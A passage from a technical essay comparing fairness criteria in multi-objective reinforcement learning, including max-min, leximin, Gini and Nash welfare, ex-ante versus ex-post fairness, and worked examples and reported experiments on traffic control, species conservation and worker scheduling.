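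Epstein and Segal mention other reasons for lotteries. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said that the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly because a lot guards against partiality. That reason would hold even if having a chance had no value in itself.

Harsanyi replied that accidents of birth are already a lottery, so an artificial one adds nothing. Epstein and Segal answered that their case for tossing a coin applies only when the options are equally good in light of what has already happened. If both people have already had a fair chance, a coin toss may be unnecessary or even harmful.

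Another common reply, which Bradley and Stefánsson trace to John Broome, is to include the fairness of the lottery in the description of the outcome. Losing after a fair draw is then better for Bob than losing without one. If the difference is worth 1 to him, and a fair win is worth no less to Ann than an unfair one, the expected minimum rises from 0 to 1 when the coin toss replaces the gift. The same adjustment works for a reward function, but somebody has to choose how much the fair draw is worth. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in the reply but object that it leaves open exactly how to redescribe the outcomes.

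### Judging by final outcomes

Fleurbaey criticizes ex-ante fairness with an example about climate change. Suppose climate change will either benefit the far north and south and harm the tropics, or do the reverse. In both scenarios, the distribution of well-being ends up much worse than it would be without climate change. But if everyone has a chance of gaining, nobody's expected utility need fall. Under a criterion based only on expected utilities, the change would then count as harmless, yet it would count as a disaster as soon as anyone knew which scenario was coming.

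The running example has the same structure. Someone who judges a finished run by its smallest return prefers (10,10) to both (30,0) and (0,30). By that standard, always taking a3 is better than the single coin however the coin lands, but the minimum of expected returns is higher for the coin (15) than for a3 (10). Fleurbaey requires a criterion to respect "dominance", which rules out such reversals. He argues that an observer who already knew how the coin would land, and who shared our view of final outcomes, would advise us to take a3 in either case, and that we should follow this advice because we can work it out without knowing how the coin will land.

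Defenders of ex-ante fairness can point out that Ann and Bob each have an expected utility of 2 under both the coin and the even split, so neither has a reason to object to the coin. Fleurbaey answers that this respects only the preferences they have before they know the result. Once they know it, one would want the coin and the other the split, and he gives priority to the one who is worse off. Chouaki and colleagues can give the same answer when their criterion selects (10,10) over expected returns of (10,11).

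Some ex-post criteria reject a risk that everyone shares equally and would gladly take. The expected minimum avoids this problem, because if Ann and Bob always end up with equal utility, it equals the expected utility of each. Fleurbaey gives the expected minimum as an example of the family of criteria he defends. The expected product of utilities does not belong to that family. If Ann and Bob both get 10 or both get 0, with equal probability, the expected product is 50, but it is only 36 if both get 6 for sure. A designer who maximised it would choose the gamble, which lowers the expected utility of each from 6 to 5.

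The table's last row shows a problem with the expected minimum. Bob gets 2 whatever happens, and Ann swaps a sure 2 for a coin toss between 4 and 0. Her expected utility stays at 2, yet the expected minimum falls from 2 to 1. If Bob had a sure 5 instead, it would stay at 2. The score for Ann's gamble thus depends on the utility level of someone it doesn't affect. Fleurbaey considers this a serious difficulty, since the fixed utilities of past generations could affect how we evaluate risks to future ones. But he also proves that the problem is hard to avoid. If a criterion respects dominance, and follows the expected utilities of a group that shares a risk equally while everyone else faces none, it has to be essentially a weighted sum, which has no aversion to inequality.

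### Before or after the coin lands

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, studied how society's choice depends on whether it chooses before or after the uncertainty is resolved. Suppose an operator has one machine and two users, and a fair coin decides each morning which user's jobs are easy that day. A full day of machine time produces 4 units for the user with easy jobs or 2 for the user with hard jobs. An operator who equalises the users' returns each day spends a third of the day on the easy jobs, and each user gets 4/3 units. An operator who commits in advance to doing only the easy jobs gives each user an expected 2 units a day, but one of them gets nothing each day.

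Committing early makes both users better off in expectation. Myerson's "concavity" condition allows such gains but rules out expected losses from choosing early. Suppose a rule meets this condition, is Pareto optimal, and keeps the same choice when unchosen options are removed. Myerson proves that it must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. A stricter "linearity" condition requires that timing make no difference, and only utilitarian rules can satisfy both this condition and Pareto optimality. A designer who replaces a weighted sum with max-min therefore has to specify when the parties are compared.

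Fair lotteries also face a well-known objection about timing. Once Ann has won the toss, her chance is 1 and Bob's is 0, so someone who wants equal chances seems to have a reason to toss again, and to keep doing so forever. Epstein and Segal reply that Ann and Bob no longer have equal claims, because Bob has already had his chance. A consistent planner should take that into account and stick to the result.

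Epstein and Segal's example of how replanning goes wrong has two people sharing one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and two units are worth 3. A coin toss decides who gets the health. If each person gets one unit of money, both expect 5 + 2 = 7. If the loser gets all the money, both expect 6.5. After the toss, the first plan leaves the winner with 12 and the loser with 2, and the second leaves them with 10 and 3. Before the toss, the minimum of expected utilities favours splitting the money, but a planner who looks only at the smallest final utility afterwards will give it all to the loser. Epstein and Segal use the product of utilities, which gives the same reversal. The expected minimum favours giving all the money to the loser both before and after the toss.

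People seem to find both views appealing. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) had laboratory subjects allocate lottery tickets to other people. Most commonly, subjects chose the option that was fair ex ante before learning the colour of the winning ticket, then switched to the option that was fair ex post after learning it. A designer who asks users which allocation is fair may therefore get different answers depending on when they are asked. An agent that replans during a run can be inconsistent in the same way, unless it either considers what might have happened or maximises the expected minimum and remembers the rewards so far.

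### Harm on more than one timescale

Mertens and colleagues use toxicology to argue for combining criteria. Toxicology distinguishes acute exposure, lasting up to 24 hours, from sub-acute exposure of up to 28 days, sub-chronic exposure of up to 90 days, and chronic exposure beyond that. Radiation therapy is similar because each session must spare the surrounding organs, while the total dose must kill the tumour.

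The experiment by Mertens and colleagues uses the three workers and three toxic tasks described earlier. Each worker does one task a day, and each run lasts 30 days. An S-shaped curve turns each worker's dose into a score that is near 1 when the dose is well below a limit, ½ at the limit, and near 0 well above it. The limit is 25 for a day and 400 for a month. The three workers' scores are added together. The researchers trained a separate algorithm for each criterion, and another for all three combined.

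| What the curve is applied to | Schedule that the algorithm learned |
|---|---|
| Each day's dose | Workers mostly stay on the task that matches their skill |
| Each month's total | Workers rotate, so that all three totals are close to 400, with some days above 25 |
| The long-run average of the monthly totals | The two most skilled workers rotate and stay below 400, while the least skilled worker takes on much more |
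| All three, multiplied together | The least skilled worker does the most toxic task even more often |

The daily criterion has an obvious blind spot, since the most skilled worker's 525 a month without switching is well above the monthly limit.

The monthly limit is impossible to meet for everyone. Before noise, each worker's dose is the toxicity of their task multiplied by one minus their skill (0.25, 0.4 or 0.8). Dividing each dose by that factor gives the task toxicities, which always add up to 70 + 25 + 10 = 105 a day. If no worker averages more than d a day, then 105 is at most d/0.25 + d/0.4 + d/0.8 = 7.75d, so d is at least 13.5, or about 406 a month. Noise raises the averages slightly further, because a dose cannot fall below zero.

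This helps to explain why two of the algorithms sacrificed a worker. Without noise, three equal totals of 406 give a combined monthly score of about 1.40. If the least skilled worker does the most toxic task every day, the other two can stay far below the limit, and the combined score rises to about 1.98. The sacrifice comes from adding up the workers' scores. Under max-min, equal totals would score much higher, because the lowest score would be 0.47 instead of almost 0.

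The same calculation casts some doubt on the contrast between the monthly and long-run schedules. Without noise, a fixed schedule has the same score under both criteria, so sacrificing a worker beats equal totals under the monthly criterion too. The rotation that the monthly algorithm learned is therefore probably not optimal for the monthly criterion. Each criterion had a different algorithm and only three random seeds, so part of the difference between the schedules may come from the training methods.

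The daily and monthly harms are real whichever schedule an algorithm finds, so the argument for considering several timescales does not depend on that contrast. But multiplying the scores did not protect the least skilled worker. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the employer needs more workers or better protection against the toxins. Setting separate limits on each worker's daily and monthly dose would have shown this before any training, because no schedule satisfies the monthly limit.

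## Choosing how strongly to favour the worst-served objective

Max-min depends only on the lowest return, whether it is applied to expected returns or to the returns of each run. Other welfare functions give the lowest return extra weight but still count the rest. In the examples below, a vector such as (3,5) can be either the expected returns or the returns of one run, because the welfare function treats both the same way.

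### What max-min does to the balance

Max-min tends to equalise expected returns. Suppose objective 1 has a lower expected return than objective 2, and some other policy would give objective 1 more. If the agent follows that other policy in a small enough share of its runs, objective 1's expected return rises slightly but remains the lower of the two. This raises the minimum, so the original policy was not optimal. At the optimum, therefore, either the two expected returns are equal or no policy could give the worst-served objective a higher one.

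As an example of the second case, suppose one action gives rewards (1, 5) and another gives (0, 8), with γ = 0.9. The return for objective 1 can't exceed 10, so the agent always takes the first action and gets returns of (10, 50). The problem is worse if no policy can change the lowest return. If the running example had a third objective whose reward was always 0, the minimum would be 0 under every policy, and max-min would rank an even mix of a1 and a2 the same as "always a1". A permanently blocked road could have this effect in traffic-light control.

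As in the networking example, max-min also ignores improvements to a better-served objective that leave the others unchanged, so it scores (3,3) and (3,5) equally. Given one action that yields (1,1) and another that yields (0.99,100), it picks the first.

The result also depends on the units. Suppose we halve the unit for objective 2 in the running example, so that a2 gives a reward of (0,6) instead of (0,3). The max-min policy now takes a1 two thirds of the time, which gives each objective a return of 20. In the original units, the returns have moved from (15,15) to (20,10), even though only the unit of measurement changed.

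This matters when objectives have no natural common scale. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) trains an agent to protect sea otters and the northern abalones they eat. The model gives the number of otters and the density of abalones, and two functions convert these to comparable values. The choice of functions therefore affects what counts as a balanced ecosystem. An earlier version of the problem, by Chadès and colleagues, used the per-step minimum of the two converted values as the reward.

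### Two repairs

Weighted max-min deals with units by dividing each return by a reference value c_k before taking the minimum:

min_k J_k / c_k

One choice for c_k is the highest return the agent could get on objective k if it ignored the others. In the example with changed units, these values are 30 and 60, and the agent again splits its time evenly. The result no longer depends on the units, but the goal is now for each objective to reach the same fraction of its highest possible return, so an objective with little potential gets a low target. The designer must also train a separate policy for each objective to find the reference values, and any error in them shifts the balance. Negative returns, such as those of the traffic light, also need a baseline. The designer can also use the reference values to express priorities, for example by setting c = (2,1) to aim for twice as much return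 on objective 1 as on objective 2.

Weighted max-min still ignores every objective except the lowest after scaling. Leximin, short for "lexicographic max-min", fixes that. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) defines it for expected utilities as maximising the smallest, then maximising the second-smallest among the options that achieve this, and so on. Leximin ranks (3,5) above (3,3), and the other objectives still count when no policy can improve the lowest one. It resembles the tie-break in the networking definition of max-min fairness.

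However, under leximin, no gain to the other objectives can make up for a loss to the worst-served one. Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, calls its preference for (1, 1, ..., 1) over (0, 100, ..., 100) debatable. Leximin also works poorly when returns are estimated from samples. Two policies' lowest estimated returns are almost never exactly equal, so leximin rarely goes on to compare the second-lowest, and an estimation error of 0.01 in the lowest return can outweigh a real gain of 100 elsewhere.

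### Generalized Gini welfare

Generalized Gini welfare, which the economist John Weymark introduced in 1981 to measure income inequality, allows such trade-offs. It sorts the returns from lowest to highest, v_(1) ≤ ... ≤ v_(K), and takes a weighted sum:

GGF(v) = w_1 v_(1) + w_2 v_(2) + ... + w_K v_(K)

The weights are positive, add up to 1, and strictly decrease from the lowest return to the highest. Each weight belongs to a position in the ranking, not to a particular objective, so if the north road's return rises above the south road's, the two roads swap weights.

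Siddique, Weng and Zimmer require three properties of a fair solution, and Gini welfare has all of them:

- **Efficiency.** If one vector Pareto-dominates another, it scores higher. This follows from the positive weights.
- **Impartiality.** Swapping the returns of two objectives does not change the score, because the formula sorts them anyway.
- **Equity.** The Pigou-Dalton transfer principle says that moving some return from a better-served objective to a worse-served one is an improvement, provided that the amount is smaller than the gap between them. Moving 1 unit turns (2,6) into (3,5) and raises the score by w_1 − w_2.

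As Weng notes, max-min satisfies only impartiality. With two objectives, a transfer that narrows the gap between them always raises the minimum, but with three it may not. For example, moving 2 units from the third objective to the second turns (2, 4, 10) into (2, 6, 8), and the minimum stays at 2. Impartiality suits users with equal claims better than it suits a reservoir, where the operator may have good reasons to put flood protection above power.

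The score has a second form that avoids sorting:

GGF(v) = min over all permutations σ of (w_σ(1) v_1 + ... + w_σ(K) v_K)

The Gini welfare is the lowest weighted sum of the returns over all ways of assigning the weights to the objectives. The lowest sum always pairs the largest weight with the smallest return, the second-largest with the second-smallest, and so on. Siddique, Li and Cao illustrate this with the unnormalised weights 2 and 1. The vector (3,1) gives 7 or 5 depending on the assignment, so it scores 5, and (2,3) gives 7 or 8, so it scores 7. In practice, sorting the returns gives the lowest sum without trying every permutation, and 16 objectives have about 21 trillion permutations. Because a minimum of weighted sums is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that the expected Gini welfare is never higher than the Gini welfare of the expected returns.

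### From the mean to leximin

Different weights turn Gini welfare into several familiar rules. The table scores three vectors, each with a different claim to be the best.

| Weights | (1,10,10) | (3,3,9) | (3,4,5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 7 | 5 | 4 | (1,10,10) |
| Halving: 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | 4.86 | 3.86 | 3.57 | (1,10,10) |
| Nearly all on the lowest: 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.18 | 3.06 | 3.03 | (3,3,9) |
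| Falling tenfold: 100/111, 10/111, 1/111 | 1.89 | 3.05 | 3.11 | (3,4,5) |
| All on the lowest: 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | tie |

Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the lowest return gives max-min. If the other returns keep small equal weights, their sum breaks ties, which Siddique, Weng and Zimmer call "regularized maxmin". If each weight is many times the next, the rule approaches leximin. Strict Gini weights must decrease from each return to the next, so the mean, max-min and regularized maxmin are limiting cases.

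With two objectives, w_1 is the only weight to choose, since w_2 = 1 − w_1. For example, (3,3) scores 3 whatever the weights are, and (2,6) scores 2w_1 + 6(1 − w_1) = 6 − 4w_1. The two scores are equal at w_1 = 0.75. Gini welfare is higher for (2,6) when w_1 is below 0.75 and higher for (3,3) when it is above. Moving from (3,3) to (2,6) lowers the worst-served objective by 1 and raises the other by 3, and the ratio w_1/w_2 at w_1 = 0.75 is also 3. A designer can therefore set the weights by deciding how much the better-served objective would have to gain to justify a loss of 1 to the worst-served.

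Researchers often skip this question and make each weight half the previous one. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer did so in their main experiments, and *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from the preferences of several teachers, still uses the same weights to report how well a compromise policy serves those teachers. Halving the weights favours the worst-served objective only mildly, and the degree depends on the number of objectives. With two objectives, w_1 = ⅔, which selects (2,6). With 16 objectives, the lowest return has a weight of about ½ and the other 15 share the rest, so a loss of 1 to the worst-served objective is acceptable if every other objective gains slightly more than 1.

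### Milder weights narrow the gap

The weights also affect how much it matters whether a designer averages before or after applying the welfare function. With two objectives, the lower return is half the difference below the midpoint and the higher return is half the difference above it. Since w_1 + w_2 = 1,

GGF(v) = (v_1 + v_2)/2 − (w_1 − w_2) |v_1 − v_2|/2.

With D = G_1 − G_2 as before, the same steps as for max-min give

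GGF(E[G]) − E[GGF(G)] = (w_1 − w_2) · ½ (E|D| − |E[D]|).

The second factor is the gap for max-min, so Gini weights multiply that gap by w_1 − w_2, which is ⅓ for halving weights. The policy that tosses one coin and sticks with the result had a gap of 15 under max-min. With halving weights, the welfare of its expected returns is still 15 and its expected welfare is 30 × ⅓ = 10, so the gap is 5. With equal weights the gap is zero, because the welfare is then an ordinary weighted sum of the returns.

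Milder weights can remove a disagreement between the two criteria about which policy is best. In the example by Roijers and colleagues, action a1 leads to returns of (27,0) or (0,27) with equal probability, and a2 always leads to (9,9). The Gini welfare of the expected returns is 13.5 for a1 and 9 for a2, so a1 is better. The expected Gini welfare is 27w_2 for a1 and 9 for a2, so a1 is better if w_2 is above ⅓. The two criteria therefore disagree only if w_1 is above ⅔. Below that value, a1 is better under both, although it leaves one objective with nothing in every run. Whether returns are averaged before or after computing welfare matters less because the designer has chosen weights that penalise imbalance less.

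The same reasoning extends to more objectives. Let L_k(v) be the sum of the k lowest returns. Then

GGF(v) = (w_1 − w_2) L_1(v) + (w_2 − w_3) L_2(v) + ... + w_K L_K(v).

The last term contains the sum of all returns, so the order of averaging doesn't affect it. Every other term contributes its own gap, multiplied by the difference between two neighbouring weights.

### What Gini weights did in experiments

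An early test by Weng used a simulated crossing with eight lanes. The average waiting time was 420.72 time steps with an agent trained in the ordinary way and 427.05 with one trained using Gini weights, an increase of 1.5%. The second agent spread the waiting times much more evenly over the lanes.

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer followed this with a larger study. They adapted three standard algorithms, called DQN, A2C and PPO, and compared each with its original version. The adapted DQN maximises a lower bound on the intended score, while the other two aim at the Gini welfare of the expected returns directly. The study had three test problems:

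- In species conservation, the agent can introduce otters, control their numbers, act against abalone poachers, split its effort between the last two, or do nothing. Each test run covered ten years.
- In traffic control, the agent chooses which lanes get a green light, and each of four directions is an objective.
- In a simulated data centre, the agent allocates bandwidth to 16 computers, with a penalty for long queues.

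The researchers used halving weights, with 50 training runs for each of the first two problems and 20 for the third. They measured inequality by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation across objectives divided by their mean.

In all three problems, the Gini versions had a lower coefficient of variation and a higher Gini score than the originals. The coefficient of variation is better evidence of fairness, since the agents were trained to raise the Gini score. In species conservation, the smaller of the two densities rose and the total fell. Average waiting times at the crossing also got worse, though not by much. When traffic varied over the day, the Gini version of PPO again had a worse average but a much higher Gini score.

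A second round on the species problem used steeper weights, where each weight was a tenth of the one before, which raised w_1 from ⅔ to 10/11. The Gini versions were again more balanced than the originals, but they weren't compared with the versions that used milder weights, so the results don't show how much average return a designer would lose by choosing the steeper ones.

These agents each learn one policy for one set of weights. Siddique, Li and Cao later published a successor in which a single neural network learns policies for many sets of weights, so that users can choose one afterwards. Of its three versions, the first uses only the current state, the second also uses the rewards collected so far, and the third adds random choices between actions. They tested it on species conservation, a grid where the agent gathers gold, gems and less valuable stones, and an online shop that advertises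 seven products. They compared it with PCN, GPI and Envelope, which also learn sets of policies but don't aim at fairness.

The table shows the hypervolume of each set of policies, averaged over five training runs. Hypervolume is the size of the region of return vectors that the policies in the set dominate, measured from a fixed bad outcome.

| Method | Species, 2 objectives (×10⁴) | Gathering, 3 objectives (×10⁵) | Advertising, 7 objectives (×10⁹) |
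|---|---|---|---|
| PCN | 1.81 ± 0.14 | 11.69 ± 0.90 | 10.17 ± 0.22 |
| GPI | 2.82 ± 0.03 | 7.33 ± 0.19 | 10.44 ± 0.86 |
| Envelope | 2.35 ± 0.18 | 17.51 ± 3.73 | 10.55 ± 1.96 |
| Gini, current state only | 2.22 ± 0.19 | 16.92 ± 1.63 | 10.45 ± 2.40 |
| Gini, with past rewards | 2.34 ± 0.07 | 20.38 ± 1.49 | 10.51 ± 2.42 |
| Gini, with past rewards and random choices | 2.91 ± 0.20 | 24.40 ± 2.22 | 10.62 ± 2.45 |

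The third Gini version has the highest hypervolume in every column, but only its lead in resource gathering is clearly larger than the spread between training runs. Hypervolume measures how good and varied a set of policies is, not how fair. On fairness, the Gini methods had the highest welfare scores in all three problems. They usually had the lowest coefficient of variation too, but in resource gathering the third version had a higher one because it collected more in total and much more of its best-served resource. Welfare and the coefficient of variation can easily rise together. For example, going from (2,2) to (3,6) benefits both objectives but raises the coefficient of variation from 0 to ⅓.

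The paper's claim about preferences needs some care. The researchers tested the species policies with weights of (0.1,0.9), (0.5,0.5) and (0.9,0.1), and found the Gini policies more balanced than Envelope's. But Gini weights apply to ranks, not to particular species, so (0.1,0.9) and (0.9,0.1) are the same once sorted. To make otters matter more than abalones, a designer would have to rescale the returns.

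The second claim is that remembering past rewards makes policies fairer. In the paper's example, an agent has collected (10,0) and its last action gives either (0,10) or (5,5). With a weight of 0.8 on the lower reward and 0.2 on the higher, the future rewards alone score 2 and 5, which favours the second action, but the totals score 10 and 7, which favours the first. However, a policy that always takes the first action in that state needs no memory. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer had already proved that some stationary policy, possibly a random one, always maximises the Gini welfare of the expected returns. In this example, memory corrects a learning rule that counts only future rewards, but fairness within each run can require memory.

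### Leaving the weights open

A designer who cannot settle on weights can still rule out some policies. The sums L_1, ..., L_K from the formula above make up the "Lorenz vector". One vector Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz vector is at least as high in every position and higher in at least one. For example, moving 3 units turns (8,0) into (5,3), which changes the Lorenz vector from (0,8) to (3,8), so (5,3) dominates. The dominating vector has higher Gini welfare under every choice of strictly decreasing Gini weights, because Gini welfare is then a sum of L_1, ..., L_K with positive weights.

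Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, trained a network to find the policies that no other policy Lorenz-dominates. A parameter λ relaxes this criterion, from ordinary Lorenz dominance at λ = 0 to Pareto dominance between sorted vectors at λ = 1. At λ = 1, for example, (4,2) beats (1,3) because its sorted form, (2,4), is higher in both positions. Lower values of λ leave fewer policies undominated.

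The main test was to plan a transport line in Xi'an or Amsterdam, with each city divided into 2 to 10 groups by house prices. Each objective was the share of one group's travel demand that the line met. In Xi'an, PCN kept fewer than ten policies with up to three groups but more than sixty with ten groups. The basic Lorenz method always kept fewer than ten. PCN did well on the usual measures of quality and variety when there were few groups, but the Lorenz method overtook it as the number of groups grew. GPI did much worse than both, though training was limited to 30,000 steps and GPI's original experiments on larger problems had used over 200,000.

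The Lorenz method also did better at every number of groups on "Sen welfare", which is the total return times one minus the Gini coefficient of inequality. This measure is a Gini welfare function, up to a constant factor. With two objectives, it equals 1.5 times the lower return plus 0.5 times the higher. This corresponds to w_1 = 0.75, the weight at which (3,3) and (2,6) tie. So although the method needs no weights to find its policies, this evaluation of them uses a particular set of weights.

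Lorenz dominance often leaves outcomes unranked. It cannot rank (3,3) against (2,6), whose Lorenz vectors are (3,6) and (2,8). It cannot even rule out (8,0) in favour of (3,4), because the total of 8 is higher than 7. Michailidis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and steer training towards more balanced reference points. Gini weights can rank these outcomes directly, and any w_1 above 4/7 favours (3,4) over (8,0).

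### The case for Nash welfare

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, reject both max-min and Gini weights in favour of Nash welfare, the product of the expected returns. They argue from four axioms that any measure of fairness should satisfy:

- **Pareto optimality.** A Pareto-dominant policy scores higher.
- **Anonymity.** The score doesn't depend on which agent is which.
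- **Continuity.** If policy B ranks between A and C, some mix of A and C scores the same as B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality.** The ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between each agent's returns under them.

If every state has at least four actions, any measure that satisfies all four conditions provably ranks policies by the product of the returns. Max-min fails the first and last conditions, while Gini welfare fails only the last, whatever its weights.

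The last axiom makes the ranking independent of units. In Mandal and Gan's example, two policies give two agents (½, ½) and (¾, ⅜) per step, and max-min prefers the first. Multiplying the second agent's rewards by 4 changes these to (½, 2) and (¾, 1½), and max-min then prefers the second. Gini welfare also reverses its choice, in the same direction as max-min if w_1 is above ⅔ and in the opposite direction if it is below. For w_1 = ⅔, Mandal and Gan use another example, but they make an arithmetic error, and the second policy actually wins in both units. Their conclusion still holds, because the policies in the first example tie at this weight, and doubling the second agent's original rewards breaks the tie.

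A defender of Gini weights can reply that this axiom excludes information that fairness requires. Suppose the returns are (4, 6). Multiplying the lower return by 1.25 and dividing the higher by 1.25 gives (5, 4.8), while the reverse gives (3.2, 7.5). All three pairs have a product of 24, so Nash welfare is the same whether the change helps the worse-served agent or the better-served one. Halving Gini weights (2/3 and 1/3) give 4.67 for the starting point, 4.87 for the first change and 4.63 for the second. If the returns share a scale, as waiting times do, there is little reason to ignore which agent is worse off.

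Nash welfare also needs a meaningful zero. Mandal and Gan assume rewards between 0 and 1, but the traffic light's returns are negative, and multiplying them would rank −4 and −5 above −2 and −3. The zero point matters even when returns are positive. Nash welfare ranks (2, 6) above (3, 3), but if every return falls by 1.8, it ranks (1.2, 1.2) above (0.2, 4.2). Subtracting the same amount from every return never changes a Gini ranking.

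Another possible reply is that Nash welfare is harder to learn, but the evidence for this is weaker than it seems. Mandal and Gan bound the "regret", the total welfare lost during learning compared with the best policy. Their upper bound grows exponentially with the number of agents n for Nash welfare, but does not depend on n for max-min and Gini welfare. However, Nash welfare is a product, so in episodes of H steps it can reach H^n, while the minimum can reach only H. Relative to these maximums, the upper bounds differ only by a factor of n.

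The choice of rule is harder to defend when the options are very unequal. Mandal and Gan prove that, with n agents, the best policy for Nash welfare gives each agent at least 1/n of what that agent would get under max-min. They use an example to show that this bound is tight. In a two-agent version with numbers chosen for simplicity, one action gives rewards of (0.01, 100) and the other gives (1, 1). The table shows how different rules mix the two actions.

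| Rule | Share of steps with the unequal action | Expected rewards per step |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 0% | (1, 1) |
| α-fairness with α = 2 | 8% | (0.92, 9.2) |
| Nash welfare | 50% | (0.505, 50.5) |
| Gini welfare with halving weights | 100% | (0.01, 100) |

Gini welfare gives the worst-served agent's losses a fixed weight relative to the other agent's gains, however little the worst-served agent has left. Here the better-served agent gains 100 for every 1 that the other loses, so maximising Gini welfare means taking the unequal action every time unless w_1 is more than 100 times w_2. Nash welfare gives further losses more weight as an agent's return falls, so maximising it means taking the unequal action only about half the time.

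The α-fairness rule in the table makes this effect adjustable. *FairDICE* (2025), a method for learning from recorded data, sums x^(1−α)/(1−α) over the objectives, where x is an objective's return, or log x if α = 1. The rule approaches the plain sum as α approaches 0, equals Nash welfare at α = 1, and approaches max-min as α becomes very large. It prefers (2,6) to (3,3) when α is below 2 and (3,3) when α is above 2. Like Nash welfare, it needs positive returns, but changing one objective's units can change its choice unless α = 1.

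## Why training often optimises a substitute

Every welfare function compared above except the plain mean is non-linear, but standard reinforcement learning works only for sums. A designer who chooses max-min or Gini welfare can therefore train an agent for something else. Some designers accept this because the substitute is easier to learn. Others don't notice that an algorithm's update rule implements a different criterion from the one in its description.

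### Where the Bellman equation breaks down

Most value-based algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the best available sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state:

V(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s') ]

An algorithm can work backwards by finding the best action in a late state, recording the result as a fixed number, and using that number to choose the action before. This is safe with a sum because rewards already collected add the same amount to every option, so they can't change which one is best. With a minimum, the best action can depend on the rewards already collected.

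Siddique, Weng and Zimmer illustrate this with three states, the last of which the agent never leaves. In each of the other two, it can go Up or Down. With Gini weights of 5/9 and 4/9, the best plan from the first state is to go Up both times, but an agent that starts in the second state should go Down. The following rewards produce the same reversal with γ = 0.9, if the third state pays nothing:

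| State | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| s1, leads to s2 | (4,0) | (1,1) |
| s2, leads to s3 | (0,4) | (2,2) |

Starting in s1, Up followed by Up returns (4, 3.6), while Up followed by Down returns (5.8, 1.8). Starting in s2, Up returns (0, 4) and Down returns (2, 2). By both the minimum and the Gini score, Up is the better action in s2 if the agent came from s1, but Down is better if it started in s2.

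An algorithm that works backwards, maximising the minimum in each state, first chooses Down in s2. In s1, it then compares (5.8, 1.8) with (2.8, 2.8) and chooses Down again. Its final minimum is 2.8, although another plan achieves 3.6. That plan is stationary and deterministic, so the agent could have followed it. Decision theorists call this kind of reversal dynamic inconsistency. The planner who gave all the money to the loser of a coin toss had the same problem.

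Adding past rewards to the state solves the problem for the expected minimum but not for the minimum of expected returns, where the best action can also depend on what the agent would have done in situations it didn't reach. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to one of two rooms. The first offers (4,0) or (1,1), and the second offers (0,4) or (1,1). Taking the unequal option in both rooms gives expected returns of (2,2). But an agent that plans only after entering a room will compare minimums of 0 and 1 and take (1,1). Remembering past rewards would not help, because the agent has collected none when it enters either room.

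Siddique, Weng and Zimmer prove that this dependence on the starting state disappears if the objective is the long-run average reward and the environment is "weakly communicating". Roughly, the agent must be able to travel between all the states that matter in the long run. Most deep learning code needs a discount factor γ, so it optimises the discounted objective as a substitute for the average one. The loss from this substitution shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. In their traffic test, the Gini version of PPO scored about the same with γ = 0.99 as with γ = 0.99999.

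### What a single reward cannot express

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that an engineer can almost never avoid these problems by designing a single reward, in a specific sense. The reward must be a scalar that depends only on the current state and action, and it must rank every stationary policy exactly as max-min over expected returns does, with the same states, transitions and discount factor. If any such reward exists, some weighted sum of the original rewards also works. They conclude that none exists for max-min unless one objective has the lowest expected return under every policy, in which case that objective's own reward is enough.

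In the running example, if the agent takes a1 with probability p and a2 otherwise, the smaller expected return is 30p up to p = ½ and 30(1 − p) after that. The expected return from any single reward is a straight line in p, so it cannot match this rise and fall.

The result needs one more exception, which the paper omits. Suppose one action gives rewards of (3,5) and another gives (0,−1). The second objective has the lower expected return when the agent takes the first action less than a third of the time, and the first objective has the lower one otherwise, so neither is always the lowest. Yet taking the first action more often raises both returns, so ranking policies by expected return on the first reward alone gives the same order as max-min.

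Requiring a reward to rank every policy correctly is a strong requirement. Skalse and Abate argue that it is justified because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to compare imperfect policies correctly. If only the optimum matters, then for any deterministic stationary policy, some reward makes it optimal. But a designer would have to know that policy in advance, and the best max-min policy may choose actions at random. A reward that makes a random mix of actions optimal also makes each of those actions optimal on its own, as equal weights do in the running example.

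Skalse and Abate also suggest that the best policy may not be stationary, because the best action may depend on how much of each reward the agent has collected. This intuition fits the expected minimum better than the minimum of expected returns, which is the objective they define. For their objective, some stationary policy is always optimal, and the theorem holds because the minimum is not linear.

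The theorem rules out choosing one reward in advance and running ordinary reinforcement learning code on it, but it does not rule out algorithms that change the weights during training or add past rewards to the state.

### The usual substitutes

The table shows a policy that each common substitute can select in the running example. Where several policies tie, it shows an unfavourable one.

| What training maximises | A policy it can select | Minimum of expected returns | Expected minimum |
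|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with equal weights | Always a1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total return, with a floor of 5 for each objective | a1 with probability 1/6, otherwise a2 | 5 | about 5 |
| Per-step minimum | Always a3 | 10 | 10 |
| Soft minimum of expected returns | Toss one coin, then repeat that action | 15 | 0 |
| Expected minimum | Start with a1, then serve the lower total | 15 | 15 |

A weighted average is never below the smallest of its parts, so a **weighted sum** is an upper bound on the minimum of expected returns. A high weighted sum therefore guarantees nothing for the worst-served objective. With the right weights, the maximum weighted sum does equal the max-min optimum. In the running example, the maximum is 30 times the larger weight, which is lowest at equal weights, where it equals the optimum of 15. But Park and colleagues point out that those weights still don't rule out "always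 a1". Siddique, Li and Cao prove that policies with the highest Gini welfare are always among those that maximise some weighted sum, but this result doesn't rule out "always a1" either.

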